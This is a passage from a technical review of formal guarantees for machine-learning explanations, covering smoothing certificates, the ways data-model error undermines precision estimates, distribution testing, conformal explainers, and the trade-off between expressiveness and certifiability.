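SCA doesn't need smoothing, but mild smoothing (λ ≥ 1/2) often raised the stability rate when Jin and colleagues tested random selections from 200 images and 200 tweets. The gain was largest for ResNet50 and ResNet18, and larger for RoBERTa than for the Vision Transformer. As smoothing increased, accuracy declined more gradually for the two transformers, probably because their training already involves random masking.

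The paper supports this finding with a theorem. If the original classifier's stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ, the smoothed classifier's rate is at least 1 − λQ/γ. Here γ is the distance between the output and the decision boundary when the classifier is given the selected features, and Q is the sum of the effects of further features.

The proof has a gap because Q leaves out joint effects between selected and added features. Suppose the classifier computes x1 AND x2, and the explanation selects x1. Adding x2 = 1 flips the output, yet Q is zero and the theorem implies a stability rate of 1. Including the joint effects in Q repairs the proof.

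A second problem is that the theorem uses the same γ for both classifiers, although smoothing also changes the distance to the boundary. If the features' effects add up and a blank input lies on the boundary, smoothing multiplies both this distance and the effects by λ, so neither the predictions nor the stability rate changes. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

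### Certificates for the attribution map

Randomized smoothing can also certify the attribution map itself, pixel by pixel and for any attribution method. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and marks the pixels with the highest scores. A pixel counts as important if most of the maps mark it. If a share p of them does, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the pixel stays important under every change to the image with a Euclidean norm below

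σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice p is a lower confidence bound, because one can compute only finitely many maps.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, shifts each value by about a fifth of one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

This certificate protects users against tiny changes to the image that would rearrange the map, but it does not cover how the classifier behaves when given only the important pixels. Jin and colleagues list other certificates, such as those showing that the ranking of the scores is robust or that an explanation withstands the removal of features. A map can be robust without depending on the classifier at all. For example, a method that always highlights the centre of the image would get a perfect certificate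 for every pixel.

### Stable explanations without information

A constant classifier returns the same class for every input. Every set of features, including the empty set, is then consistent and stable at any radius. None of these sets carries information about the output, because the output is already certain. The output also carries no information about the true class.

Strong smoothing pushes a classifier towards a constant output. Suppose h computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3), hidden features are set to 0, and each feature is shown independently with probability λ. At (1,1,1) with λ = 1/2, the smoothed output is the probability that a mask shows x1 and at least one of the other two, which is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. No other input has a higher output, and 3/8 is below the threshold of 1/2, so the smoothed classifier always returns class 0. It also does so for any smaller λ, and therefore for every λ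 that permits a certificate. In real networks, fine-tuning on masked inputs counteracts this effect, and high test accuracy rules out a constant classifier.

Even when a classifier is accurate, consistent and stable explanations can have low precision, as the photographs of boats and islands show. Suppose a classifier predicts correctly whenever its input includes part of a boat or an island. Otherwise, it predicts "boat" if the input has more sea than sky and "island" if it has more sky than sea. An explainer selects 16 patches of sea for each boat and 16 patches of sky for each island. Adding up to 15 patches from the same photograph never flips the prediction, so the explanations are stable with a radius of 15. They are also consistent, and the classifier is always right about full photographs. But photographs of both classes contain sea and sky, so the selected patches have a precision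 of only 1/2.

An explanation can be stable and still have low precision, because stability compares an input with partly hidden copies of itself, while precision compares it with other inputs. In the three-bit example at (1,0,0), hiding x2 and x3 changes nothing because both are already 0. The set {x1} is therefore perfectly stable, but x1 = 1 has a precision of only 1/4 for the output 0.

### Ruling out functions

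A stability certificate can still narrow down what the classifier could be. At (1,1,1), the stability of {x1, x2} means that the classifier also outputs 1 at (1,1,0). This excludes 64 of the 128 functions that return 1 at (1,1,1). Learning that {x1, x2} is a sufficient set would exclude the same number. But at (1,0,0), the stability of {x1} excludes no function.

For photographs, the certificate constrains the classifier's output only on copies with blacked-out patches, which are off-distribution. A rich enough model class contains functions that meet these constraints and still fit any labels on a sample of real photographs, just as it does when the constraint is a weak counterfactual. Günther and colleagues' positive result for gradients with a local assurance avoids this problem because the assurance covers every input in a ball around x.

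The argument behind multiplicative smoothing proves more than Xue and colleagues claim. With λ = 1/8, each patch is hidden in 56 of the 64 masks, so replacing it with arbitrary content can change the average by at most 1/8, the same limit as for revealing it. If the two highest probabilities for the full image differ by 0.8, no replacement of any three patches can change the class. Every set of 61 patches is then a sufficient set for the smoothed classifier, and establishing this takes 64 runs of h and no solver. But because the result holds for every set of 61 patches, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

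## What a guarantee that rests on a data model would have to state

Wäldchen et al. and Turan object that estimating precision with a data model requires trusting the model. We can work out how much trust this takes, since an estimate of precision can be wrong either because it uses too few draws from the model or because the model differs from the real data.

### Sampling error and modelling error

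The sampling error is easy to control. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 completions are enough to estimate the precision of one fixed set of features to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If an explainer tries many sets and keeps the one that looks best, its estimate for that set will be too high, but estimating the precision again from 1,060 fresh completions corrects this.

A common measure of modelling error is the total variation distance t, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If t = 0.01, the model's probability for any event is off by at most one percentage point. But precision is a conditional probability, and conditional probabilities can be off by much more.

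### How the modelling error spreads

We derived the bounds in this part ourselves, using only the definition of total variation. Let P be the real distribution and Q the model. For selected features with values z, let e(z) be the total variation distance between the distributions of completions of z under P and under Q. Precision is the probability that the classifier assigns a given class to a completion, so precision computed under Q differs from precision under P by at most e(z).

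For a fixed set of features, e(z) is at most 2t on average over real inputs. The proof uses a hybrid distribution that draws the selected features from P and the completions from Q. The hybrid differs from P only in the completions, so its distance from P is exactly the average of e(z). Its distance from Q is at most t, because the two differ only in how often each z occurs. P and Q are also at most t apart, so the distance between P and the hybrid is at most 2t.

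A small example nearly reaches this limit. Suppose that 50% of real inputs are (1,1), 1% are (1,0) and 49% are (0,1), and that the model replaces (1,0) with (0,0). Then t = 0.01. The model never produces x2 = 0 when x1 = 1, although some real inputs have those values, and it sometimes produces x2 = 0 when x1 = 0, which no real input has. The average error in the completions of x1 is therefore 0.0198.

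For a single value z that occurs with probability p, the average immediately gives e(z) ≤ 2t/p. With t = 0.01, this is 0.2 for a feature found in 10% of inputs. For a feature found in 1% it is 2, which is no bound at all, since the error can never exceed 1. A direct argument halves the bound. Let q be the model's probability for z and suppose that q ≤ p. For any event B among the inputs containing z,

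P(B)/p − Q(B)/q ≤ (P(B) − Q(B))/p ≤ t/p.

If q is larger than p, the same argument with P and Q swapped gives t/q, which is even smaller. The error is now at most 0.1 at 10%, but there is still no guarantee at 1%.

The bound t/p cannot be improved, because the data with too many ships on water reaches it. Suppose ships appear in 5% of photographs, and the model puts 99% of them on water when the true share is 80%. Then t is only 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, but the precision of the ship is off by 0.19, which is exactly t/p.

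*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses the same distance between completions to bound how much an attribution can change when the input or the classifier changes. It assumes that conditional distributions can be calculated exactly, so modelling error does not arise. It also shows that if two classifiers agree on all real inputs and return values between 0 and 1, their expected outputs for the same selected features differ by at most the share of completions that are off-distribution. By our bound, this share is at most t/p. A good data model therefore limits what a dishonest developer can gain by changing the classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, but again only for features that are common enough.

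### When the explainer chooses the features

An explainer usually selects different features for different inputs. If it chooses among K sets, its error on an input is at most the sum of all K sets' errors on that input, so its average error is at most 2Kt. With t = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 at K = 50 and is uninformative from there on. An explainer that selects one pixel out of 784 has K = 784, so a bound of 0.05 would require t to be about 0.00003.

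The fish-and-fruit images show that letting the explainer choose what to show can greatly increase the error, so the dependence on K is not just an artefact of a crude proof. Take 99 kinds of fish and 99 kinds of fruit, which give 198 images with a single object and two crowded ones. Let the generator produce every image except the crowded ones, so that t = 2/200 = 0.01. For a question fixed in advance, such as whether the image contains a trout, the average error is also 0.01. But suppose the explainer shows whichever object the image contains. Under the generator each object has a precision of 1, while its true precision is 1/2, because every object also appears in a crowded image of the other class. The error is then 1/2 on 99% of all images.

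These images cause trouble here for the same reason they make κ necessary in the Merlin-Arthur bound. A few rare inputs contain very many features, so anyone who overlooks those inputs misjudges all of the features at once.

### Why nobody can check t for images

The user of such a guarantee needs evidence that t is small. Statisticians call this problem identity testing. The task is to decide, from samples, whether an unknown distribution over n possible outcomes equals a known one or is at least ε away from it in total variation. The best possible test needs on the order of √n/ε² samples.

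*Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) restates the example that explains the square root. Suppose the known distribution is uniform over n outcomes and the unknown one is uniform over a random half of them. The distance between them is 1/2, but the samples give no evidence that half the outcomes are missing until some outcome occurs twice. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only after about √n samples.

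A learned model is never exactly right, and a test for equality may reject a model that is close enough to use. The user needs a tolerant test, which accepts a model within ε₁ of the data and rejects one that is more than ε₂ away. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that, up to logarithmic factors, this takes

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}

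samples. The table applies both formulas to binary features, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Binary features | Possible inputs | Samples to tell t = 0 from t ≥ 0.02 | Samples to tell t ≤ 0.01 from t ≥ 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 80,000 | 170,000 |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.6 million | 50 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 82 million | 32 billion |
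| 784 (a black-and-white digit) | 10^236 | 10^121 | 10^236 |

With ten features the check is feasible, but there is little need for a data model, because a dataset large enough for the tolerant test contains most combinations of feature values many times over and we can just count the classes. No dataset will ever be large enough to run the test with 784 features.

*Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) notes in its review of the field that some tests need far fewer samples if they can request draws that satisfy a condition. This does not help with explanations, because it would require obtaining a new real photograph with the same 200 pixels, and anyone who could do that would not need a data model.

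For photographs, t is also probably close to its maximum of 1. Total variation does not account for how similar two images are, so a generator whose images all carry faint traces of their origin can be at a distance of almost 1 from real photographs even if people cannot tell them apart. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, can be small in such a case. But a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that the distributions stay close after conditioning on exact pixel values, because a tiny change to a pixel can move an image from one condition to another.

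### Models with a simpler structure

The lower bounds apply to arbitrary distributions, but testing becomes much easier if both the model and the data are known to have a simple structure. A Bayesian network is a distribution described by a graph without cycles, in which each feature depends directly on only a few others. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) gives tests whose sample count, in many settings, grows more slowly than the number of features. *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing* (2016) also uses this structure to avoid the exponential lower bounds.

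With these tests, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the data have the structure. If each feature has at most one parent, for example, the distributions of pairs of features determine the joint distribution, so a test only has to compare pairs. Suppose that three bits in the real data satisfy x3 = x1 XOR x2, while the model draws them independently. Every pair of bits is uniform under both distributions, so the model passes the test. But t is 1/2, and for a classifier that returns x3, the explanation x1 = x2 = 1 has a precision of 1/2 under the model, although these two values determine the output in the real data.

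Structure also helps with completions. In a general Bayesian network, computing conditional probabilities can take exponential time, but in a tree-shaped one it is fast. Probabilistic circuits are a broader family that makes it fast by design. A circuit builds a distribution out of one-feature distributions by means of products and weighted sums. The factors of each product must concern different features, and the terms of each sum must concern the same ones. A small circuit describes the bits from the earlier example in which x1 and x2 are always equal:

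½ × [x1 = 1] × [x2 = 1] × ½ + ½ × [x1 = 0] × [x2 = 0] × ½,

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the ½ at the end of each term is the distribution of x3. To find the probability of x1 = 1, we replace the factors for x2 and x3 with 1 and get ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The probability of x1 = x2 = 1 is also ½, so x2 = 1 is certain once we know that x1 = 1. A large circuit works in the same way, and each probability takes one pass through it.

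If the classifier is a decision tree on binary features, this gives exact precision under the model. Each leaf fixes the values of a few features, so one can add up the probabilities of the leaves with the right class. For a neural network, one would still sample completions from the circuit, but each sample would come from the model's exact conditional distribution.

SHAP does not benefit in the same way. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) points out that SHAP scores for decision trees are easy to compute when features are independent. They become intractable even for trivial classifiers under a naive Bayes distribution, in which features are independent only once a single common cause is known. Each conditional probability in such a distribution is easy to calculate, but SHAP sums over exponentially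 many sets of features, whereas precision concerns only one.

Computing conditionals exactly removes an approximation inside the model but does not change t. A circuit of manageable size cannot represent every distribution, so it may fit complex data worse than a generator whose conditionals nobody can compute.

### Certifying a neighbourhood of distributions

Since nobody knows the real distribution exactly, a certificate can instead cover every distribution within some radius r of the model. For precision, the worst case has a simple form. Suppose the model gives the selected features probability q and precision a. The most harmful distribution within r takes an amount r of probability away from completions with the right class and gives it to completions with the wrong class, which leaves a precision of

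a − r/q.

This again follows from our derivation and holds whenever a is at least r/q. If 10% of applicants in a loan model combine low income with high debt, and 95% of those are rejected, the certified precision for r = 0.01 is 0.85. The guarantee uses only q, which a circuit can compute, instead of the unknown real probability p. It also holds for all features at once, so the explainer may choose any of them, but as a result rare features get no guarantee. One of the MNIST features whose classes Wäldchen and colleagues counted occurs in roughly 0.1% of the images of its two digits, so a radius of 0.0001 lowers the certified precision by about 0.1.

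Cifuentes and colleagues apply the same idea to SHAP. They assume features are binary and independent, but let each feature's probability lie anywhere in an interval. The SHAP score is then a polynomial that is linear in each probability, so it reaches its largest and smallest values when every probability is at one end or the other of its interval.

For x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (1,1,1), suppose the region contains every distribution in which the features are independent and each bit equals 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The score of x1 then ranges from 0.35 to 0.57, and the scores of x2 and x3 from 0.05 to 0.13, so x1 ranks first for every distribution in the region. But when x1 and x2 are always equal, the conditional scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, all outside these ranges, even though each bit is still 1 half the time. Widening the probability intervals would not bring this case into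 the region, because the region would still contain only distributions with independent features.

With d features there are 2^d corners. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given value is NP-complete even for decision trees. They prove the same for deciding whether a score can be zero, and whether it can be positive for one distribution and negative for another.

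They tried the method on California housing data, with eight features and a decision tree that was 80% accurate. They estimated each feature's frequency from five random subsamples and set the interval to the median plus or minus one standard deviation. In one example with subsamples of 0.4% of the data, income and distance from the ocean were clearly the top two features, but their order changed at 4 of the 256 corners. Even with subsamples of 12.8%, the full ranking depended on the distribution for 10 of the 20 houses tested. These regions show how sensitive the scores are, but they are not certificates, because one standard deviation gives no stated confidence and the researchers see no reason to expect the features in this dataset to be independent.

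### Conformal and distributionally robust methods

Conformal prediction offers guarantees without a data model. It uses a set of calibration inputs to choose a threshold, and then guarantees how often new inputs will meet it, provided that they come from the same source. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, apply this to selected features:

1. For each calibration image, find the highest attribution score at which one can cut off the pixels so that those above the cut-off still get the original class. The other pixels take a fixed baseline value.
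2. Choose a common cut-off that is no higher than these values for a share 1 − ε of the calibration images.
3. For a new image, select all pixels with scores above the common cut-off.

Under the theorem, the probability of leaving out a pixel needed to preserve the class is at most ε. Every image goes through the same procedure, so the guarantee already covers the choice of features, and no factor K appears. In tests with five attribution methods on six datasets, a fast version of SHAP did best at preserving the class with small regions.

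The guarantee shows only that the selected pixels contain a set that preserves the class. The full selection may not preserve it, because adding pixels can change the class, as when one extra patch switched the prediction from goldfish to axolotl. A stricter first step would fix this by requiring the class to stay the same at every lower cut-off too. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to inputs whose missing pixels are replaced with baseline values, so it would certify consistency, not precision. It also holds only on average over images, so it may fail for a particular one.

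The method works because a single image is enough to check whether the class stays the same. Precision cannot be checked this way, because an image supplies only one completion of its own features. Conformal prediction therefore cannot replace the data model when the user wants to know the precision.

Distributionally robust optimisation seeks solutions that hold for every distribution near a given one, and a certificate for precision would need to hold in the same way. Recent work mostly applies the method to other kinds of explanation. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives certified ranges for the influence of individual training examples when the training data shift within a Wasserstein distance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods for finding counterfactuals that stay valid when the data change and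 the developer retrains the model. Neither paper covers the precision of selected features.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) covers scores for input features under a changing distribution, but it proposes a metric rather than a certificate. The metric is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the distance between the average attributions before and after the change. If half of all inputs have the scores (1,0), the other half have (0,1), and the change swaps them, the average stays the same. The metric then equals 1, which indicates perfect reliability, although every explanation has changed.

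### What a certificate has to contain

A certificate of precision that rests on a data model would need at least five things:

1. A named model Q and a radius r, with the distance in which r is measured.
2. The probability q that the model gives to the selected features, and the resulting bound on the conditional error, which is r/q for total variation.
3. A guarantee that survives the explainer's choice of features, either because it holds for all features at once or because it covers the whole procedure.
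4. A test on held-out data from the place where the classifier will be used, which a bad model would have failed.
5. Evidence that the model does not share the classifier's biases.

The fourth item can refute a model but cannot establish r. For a fixed set of features, each held-out input is a fair draw from the real completions of its own selected values, so comparing the model's predicted class probabilities with the observed frequencies on a few thousand inputs will expose a large average error. The XOR model would still pass, because it predicts each class with probability 1/2 and each class occurs half the time. The check is also invalid when the explainer picks features after seeing the whole input, because that input is then no longer a fair draw from the completions.

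The fifth item is separate because the fourth cannot reveal a bias that the held-out data share, such as too many ships on water. The radius has to cover both the distance between the model and the dataset and the distance between the dataset and the world. Training the generator on data from another source would help if that source does not have the same bias.

For small tables with common feature values, someone could supply all five today. For photographs, nobody can justify a useful r, and q is so small that even a tiny r would leave no guarantee.

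### The adversarial set-up makes different assumptions

The Merlin-Arthur game replaces the model of the completions with the assumption that κ/α is small, where κ is the asymmetric feature correlation and α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's.

The game also depends on how well the test data represent the world, but a mismatch weakens the guarantee less than it does in a data model. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the mismatch adds to both measured error rates, with no factor K and no division by the probability of a feature. In the earlier case of a 5% completeness error and a 2% soundness error, with balanced classes and equally strong provers, suppose the real distribution of each class is within 0.01 of the test distribution. The guaranteed precision then falls from 0.93 to 0.91 for κ = 1, and from 0.78 to 0.70 for κ = 10. But κ and α must now hold for the real distribution,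 and the guarantee is still an average. For a single feature, one has to subtract the full difference between its class frequencies in the dataset and in the world, which was 0.19 for the ships.

| | Data model | Merlin-Arthur game |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified quantity | t, the distance between the model and the world | κ/α, and the distance between the test data and the world |
| Effect on the guarantee | lowers a feature's precision by up to t/p | κ/α multiplies the soundness error; the distance adds to both error rates |
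| What the guarantee covers | single features, if they are common | the average over all inputs |
| Small tables | testable for about ten binary features | Morgana can search everything, so only κ remains unknown |
| Photographs | t is untestable and probably large | κ is unknown and could be as large as the number of features in an image |

On a census table with 14 columns, the game has a clear advantage over a data model. An exhaustive Morgana makes α at least 1, while Wäldchen and colleagues describe modelling the distribution of such a table as involved and say that doing it badly leads to wrong explanations.

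On photographs, both approaches depend on a number that nobody has measured. Merlin and Arthur can exploit a large κ only by learning a code that works on new images, but a generator can mislead simply by missing some rare inputs, as in the fish-and-fruit example. This is an ordinary failure for a model trained on limited data.

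## How much expressiveness a guarantee costs

Guarantees have been easiest to obtain for small tables and simple models, which suggests that a developer who wants one has to give up expressiveness. Getting a guarantee could mean that an explanation rules out less, that it takes longer to compute, or that the classifier is less accurate on new data. A model class can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, though they are easy to confuse.

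For a decision tree of any depth, an algorithm can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient, but Günther and colleagues show that SHAP scores on trees of unlimited depth are uninformative by their standard. For Lipschitz networks, by contrast, a counterfactual and its output are informative if the user knows the Lipschitz constant, but finding the nearest counterfactual is as hard as for any other ReLU network. This is because dividing a ReLU network's output by a large enough constant makes it change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the sign of the output gives the class, the division doesn't change any input's class, so the search is the same as before.

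### Which models are easy to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank model classes by how hard it is to answer questions about single outputs. They compare linear models, ReLU networks and free binary decision diagrams, all on binary features. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and it tests no feature twice on any path.

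| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions get class 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

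A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. To solve the Σ₂ᵖ problem here, one has to find a set and then prove, as in a coNP problem, that no completion violates the guarantee. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a formula's solutions.

Linear models are easy to query because each feature contributes separately. Suppose a model returns 1 if 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x4 is at least 5, and 0 otherwise, and the input is (1,1,1,1). The worst completion sets every free feature to 0, so a set is sufficient if its weights add up to at least 5. Taking the largest weights first gives {x1, x2}, and no smaller set is sufficient. Switching features off in the same order gives the smallest change that flips the class. Switching off x1 leaves a sum of 5, so the model still returns 1, but switching off x2 as well leaves 3, and the model returns 0.

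Additive models, which sum one curve per feature, allow the same shortcut if one knows the lowest point of each curve. The shortcut no longer works if the model also includes functions of two features, and finding the worst completion can then amount to Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's vertices into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

Two of the hard problems in the table have easier substitutes. Counting completions exactly is hard, but random sampling gives a good estimate. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a decision tree is hard, but the deletion algorithm finds a minimal one with a single fast check per feature. For networks even that check is hard, which is the main computational disadvantage of using a network.

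The ranking also measures time relative to model size, and the same function can need models of very different sizes. In a decision tree, the features tested on the path to a leaf form a sufficient set. A majority vote over 101 binary features has no sufficient set with fewer than 51 features, so a tree that computes it needs at least 2^51 leaves. A linear model can compute the same vote with 101 equal weights, and a decision diagram that merges branches with the same count needs only a few thousand nodes.

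Barceló and colleagues also compare networks of different depths. When the weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strict. They present their results as a worst-case comparison that depends on the choice of questions, not as a definition of interpretability.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extend the analysis in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proving that finding a network's smallest sufficient set stays NP-complete even if the unselected features take a single fixed value. Checking one set then takes one run of the network, so the problem is hard only because there are so many sets to check. Other later papers cover other model classes (*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, 2025; *Additive Models Explained*, 2025), probabilistic guarantees (*Probabilistic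 Explanations for Linear Models*, 2025), and explanations restricted to realistic inputs (*Hard to Explain*, 2024).

### What simple models lose on tables

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that simple models have to be less accurate. According to *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023), she argues that many different models usually perform almost equally well on a task and that at least one of them is typically simple, so developers should look for that model instead of explaining a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, adds that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data.

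Older comparisons support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

Newer benchmarks show a clearer gap. *TabArena* (2025) compares models on 51 datasets by "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's on each dataset, as a percentage, averaged over the datasets. Among tuned single models, this was 7.8% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 15.0% for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model whose parts users can plot. For linear models it was 31.4%. If the best method had an ROC AUC of 0.900, meaning that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 90% of the time, gaps of this size would correspond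 to about 0.892 for CatBoost, 0.882 for the EBM and 0.854 for a linear model.

The best black boxes have since improved. On the same 51 datasets, *TabAbax* (2026) reports an improvability of 16.9% for tuned CatBoost and only 3.3% for LimiX-2, a network pretrained on many tables before it makes predictions for a new one. EBMs already trailed CatBoost in 2025, so their gap to the best model has probably grown.

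Results differ greatly between tasks, which these averages don't show. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) tests additive models on six datasets. The paper's model, also called BAM, sums 15 smooth bumps, each a function of at most two features. The table shows the results for two of the datasets.

| Model | Bike rentals: error (lower is better) | Diabetes: ROC AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
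| EBM, one feature per curve | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 simple bumps | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs of features | 49.4 | 0.831 |

On the diabetes data, a linear model predicts almost as well as more expressive models. On bike rentals, adding pairs of features to the EBM halves its error but also removes the shortcut for finding the worst completion. BAM achieves about two thirds of that error reduction with shapes that are easier to read.

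*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models take significantly longer to train.

For images and language, Rudin's argument is much weaker. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for these tasks before networks that learn their own features overtook that approach. *Interpretable Machine Learning* replies that interpretable vision models match black boxes even on difficult benchmarks. But these models typically use a deep network to compare images with learned prototypes or describe them by concepts, so a guarantee about the pixels would still have to cover that network.

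### Networks trained to be explained

A developer can train an ordinary network to have small sufficient sets instead of choosing a simpler model class. Bassan and colleagues' network outputs a class, along with a score for each feature, and selects the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the network runs a second time with only the selected features intact. One penalty applies if the predicted class changes, and another grows with the number of selected features.

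The other features can take fixed values, random values, or adversarial values meant to change the class. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training and the share of test explanations that preserved the class.

| Data and network | Unselected features | Change in accuracy, in points | Share of features selected | Class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | attacked | +0.15 | 1.4% | 99.3% |
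| MNIST, feed-forward | random | +0.36 | 0.65% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | attacked | −1.96 | 13.0% | 90.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | attacked | −4.7 | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), BERT | random | −0.87 | 49.7% | 95.7% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), BERT | random | −0.61 | 53.7% | 95.4% |

Accuracy falls little except on ImageNet, where the attack also changes the class for about one image in five. The last column reports tests rather than proofs, since an attack that finds no counterexample within its radius of 0.12 may have missed one. A solver would still have to determine whether one exists.

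The tiny sets for MNIST also need careful interpretation. When the other pixels are given random values, about five pixels are enough to preserve the class. But the selector and the classifier share their hidden layers and are trained without an adversary, so they could have learned a code in which the positions of the selected pixels indicate the digit. When an attack changes the other pixels instead, a small set may only mean that the network has become robust to changes of the size the attack allows.

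Robust networks are another candidate. Günther and colleagues note that people can often make sense of these networks' gradients, which fits their result that gradients are informative when they change slowly. They also mention that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reportedly have desirable explanations, but they don't say how much accuracy either kind of network loses. The CIFAR-10 result above gives a rough indication, since attacking the unselected pixels during training resembles ordinary adversarial training. Smoothing also makes a classifier Lipschitz, and it reduces accuracy more when the radius to be certified is larger.

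A Lipschitz constant of 1 means little by itself, because rescaling the output achieves it for free. What matters is how far the output stays from the decision boundary at that constant. Even this need not cost accuracy on a given dataset. If inputs of different classes are always at least r apart, consider the function

f(x) = ½ × (distance to the nearest input of class −1 − distance to the nearest input of class 1).

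If inputs from two classes are always at least a distance r apart in a dataset, there is a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, classifies every input in the dataset correctly, and has an output of at least r/2 in absolute value on each of them. A Lipschitz constraint with a large margin therefore doesn't force errors on well-separated data. The difficulty is learning such a function that also classifies new images correctly.

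### One network may be simpler than its class

The impossibility results apply to whole model classes, but a trained network is a single function and may behave far more simply than its architecture allows. If so, a developer could train a flexible network and then show that it turned out simple, so the trade-off between expressiveness and guarantees is not inherent.

To apply such a guarantee to a particular network, someone has to certify a bound on that network's complexity. The bound could be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gradient changes, or a distance to some shallow tree. It has to cover the inputs being explained and be tight enough to support a conclusion. The guarantee then only has to hold for functions that satisfy the bound, rather than for all networks. Penalizing large weights during training is not enough, because it encourages simplicity without establishing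 how simple the resulting network is.

Computing bounds for a network layer by layer tends to make them loose, as it does when checking sufficient sets. For example, if two hidden units each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and always have the same value, their difference has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but a bound that treats them separately gives 2.

Agreement with a simple model is easier to certify, because random samples are enough. Suppose a shallow tree and the network disagree on a share η of real inputs, and one leaf of the tree covers a share q of inputs. Then the two disagree on at most a share η/q of the inputs in that leaf. So for any input in the leaf on which they agree, the tests on the path to the leaf have a precision of at least 1 − η/q for the network itself.

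If the tree and the network disagree on 0.7% of 10,000 held-out inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that their true disagreement rate η is at most 2%. In a tree with eight equally large leaves, the precision is then at least 0.84 wherever the two agree. Averaged over all inputs, it is at least 1 − 2η, or 0.96. This certificate needs no solver, no generator and no bound on κ. It requires that a suitable tree exists, that the developer fixed it before drawing the held-out inputs, and that these inputs come from the setting where the network will be used.

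### When a simple approximation exists

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when decision trees built from simple tests can approximate a complex classifier. They consider every possible distribution of the data and prove that exactly one of three cases holds, provided that the family of tests has finite VC dimension, a standard limit on its richness:

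- For some distribution, no finite tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no function of the desired accuracy limits the depth they need.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

Suppose a classifier on the plane returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and 0 outside it. If the tests can use only the horizontal coordinate, no tree can separate a point inside the circle from a point outside that lies directly above it. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disk, but it needs more lines as the data concentrate near the circle.

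Now suppose that no data lie between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon drawn around the disk fits into this gap, so eight lines classify every input correctly, however the data are distributed. A gap of 0.01 requires 23 lines. As with Lipschitz functions, a margin between the classes makes a simple description possible.

The proof uses boosting, which combines weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose that under every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/2 − γ, slightly better than a coin toss. Then, on any finite sample, the majority vote of a limited number of such trees classifies every point correctly. Stacking the trees on top of one another gives a single tree that computes this vote, and its depth does not depend on the sample. If the sample is large enough, the result extends to the whole distribution.

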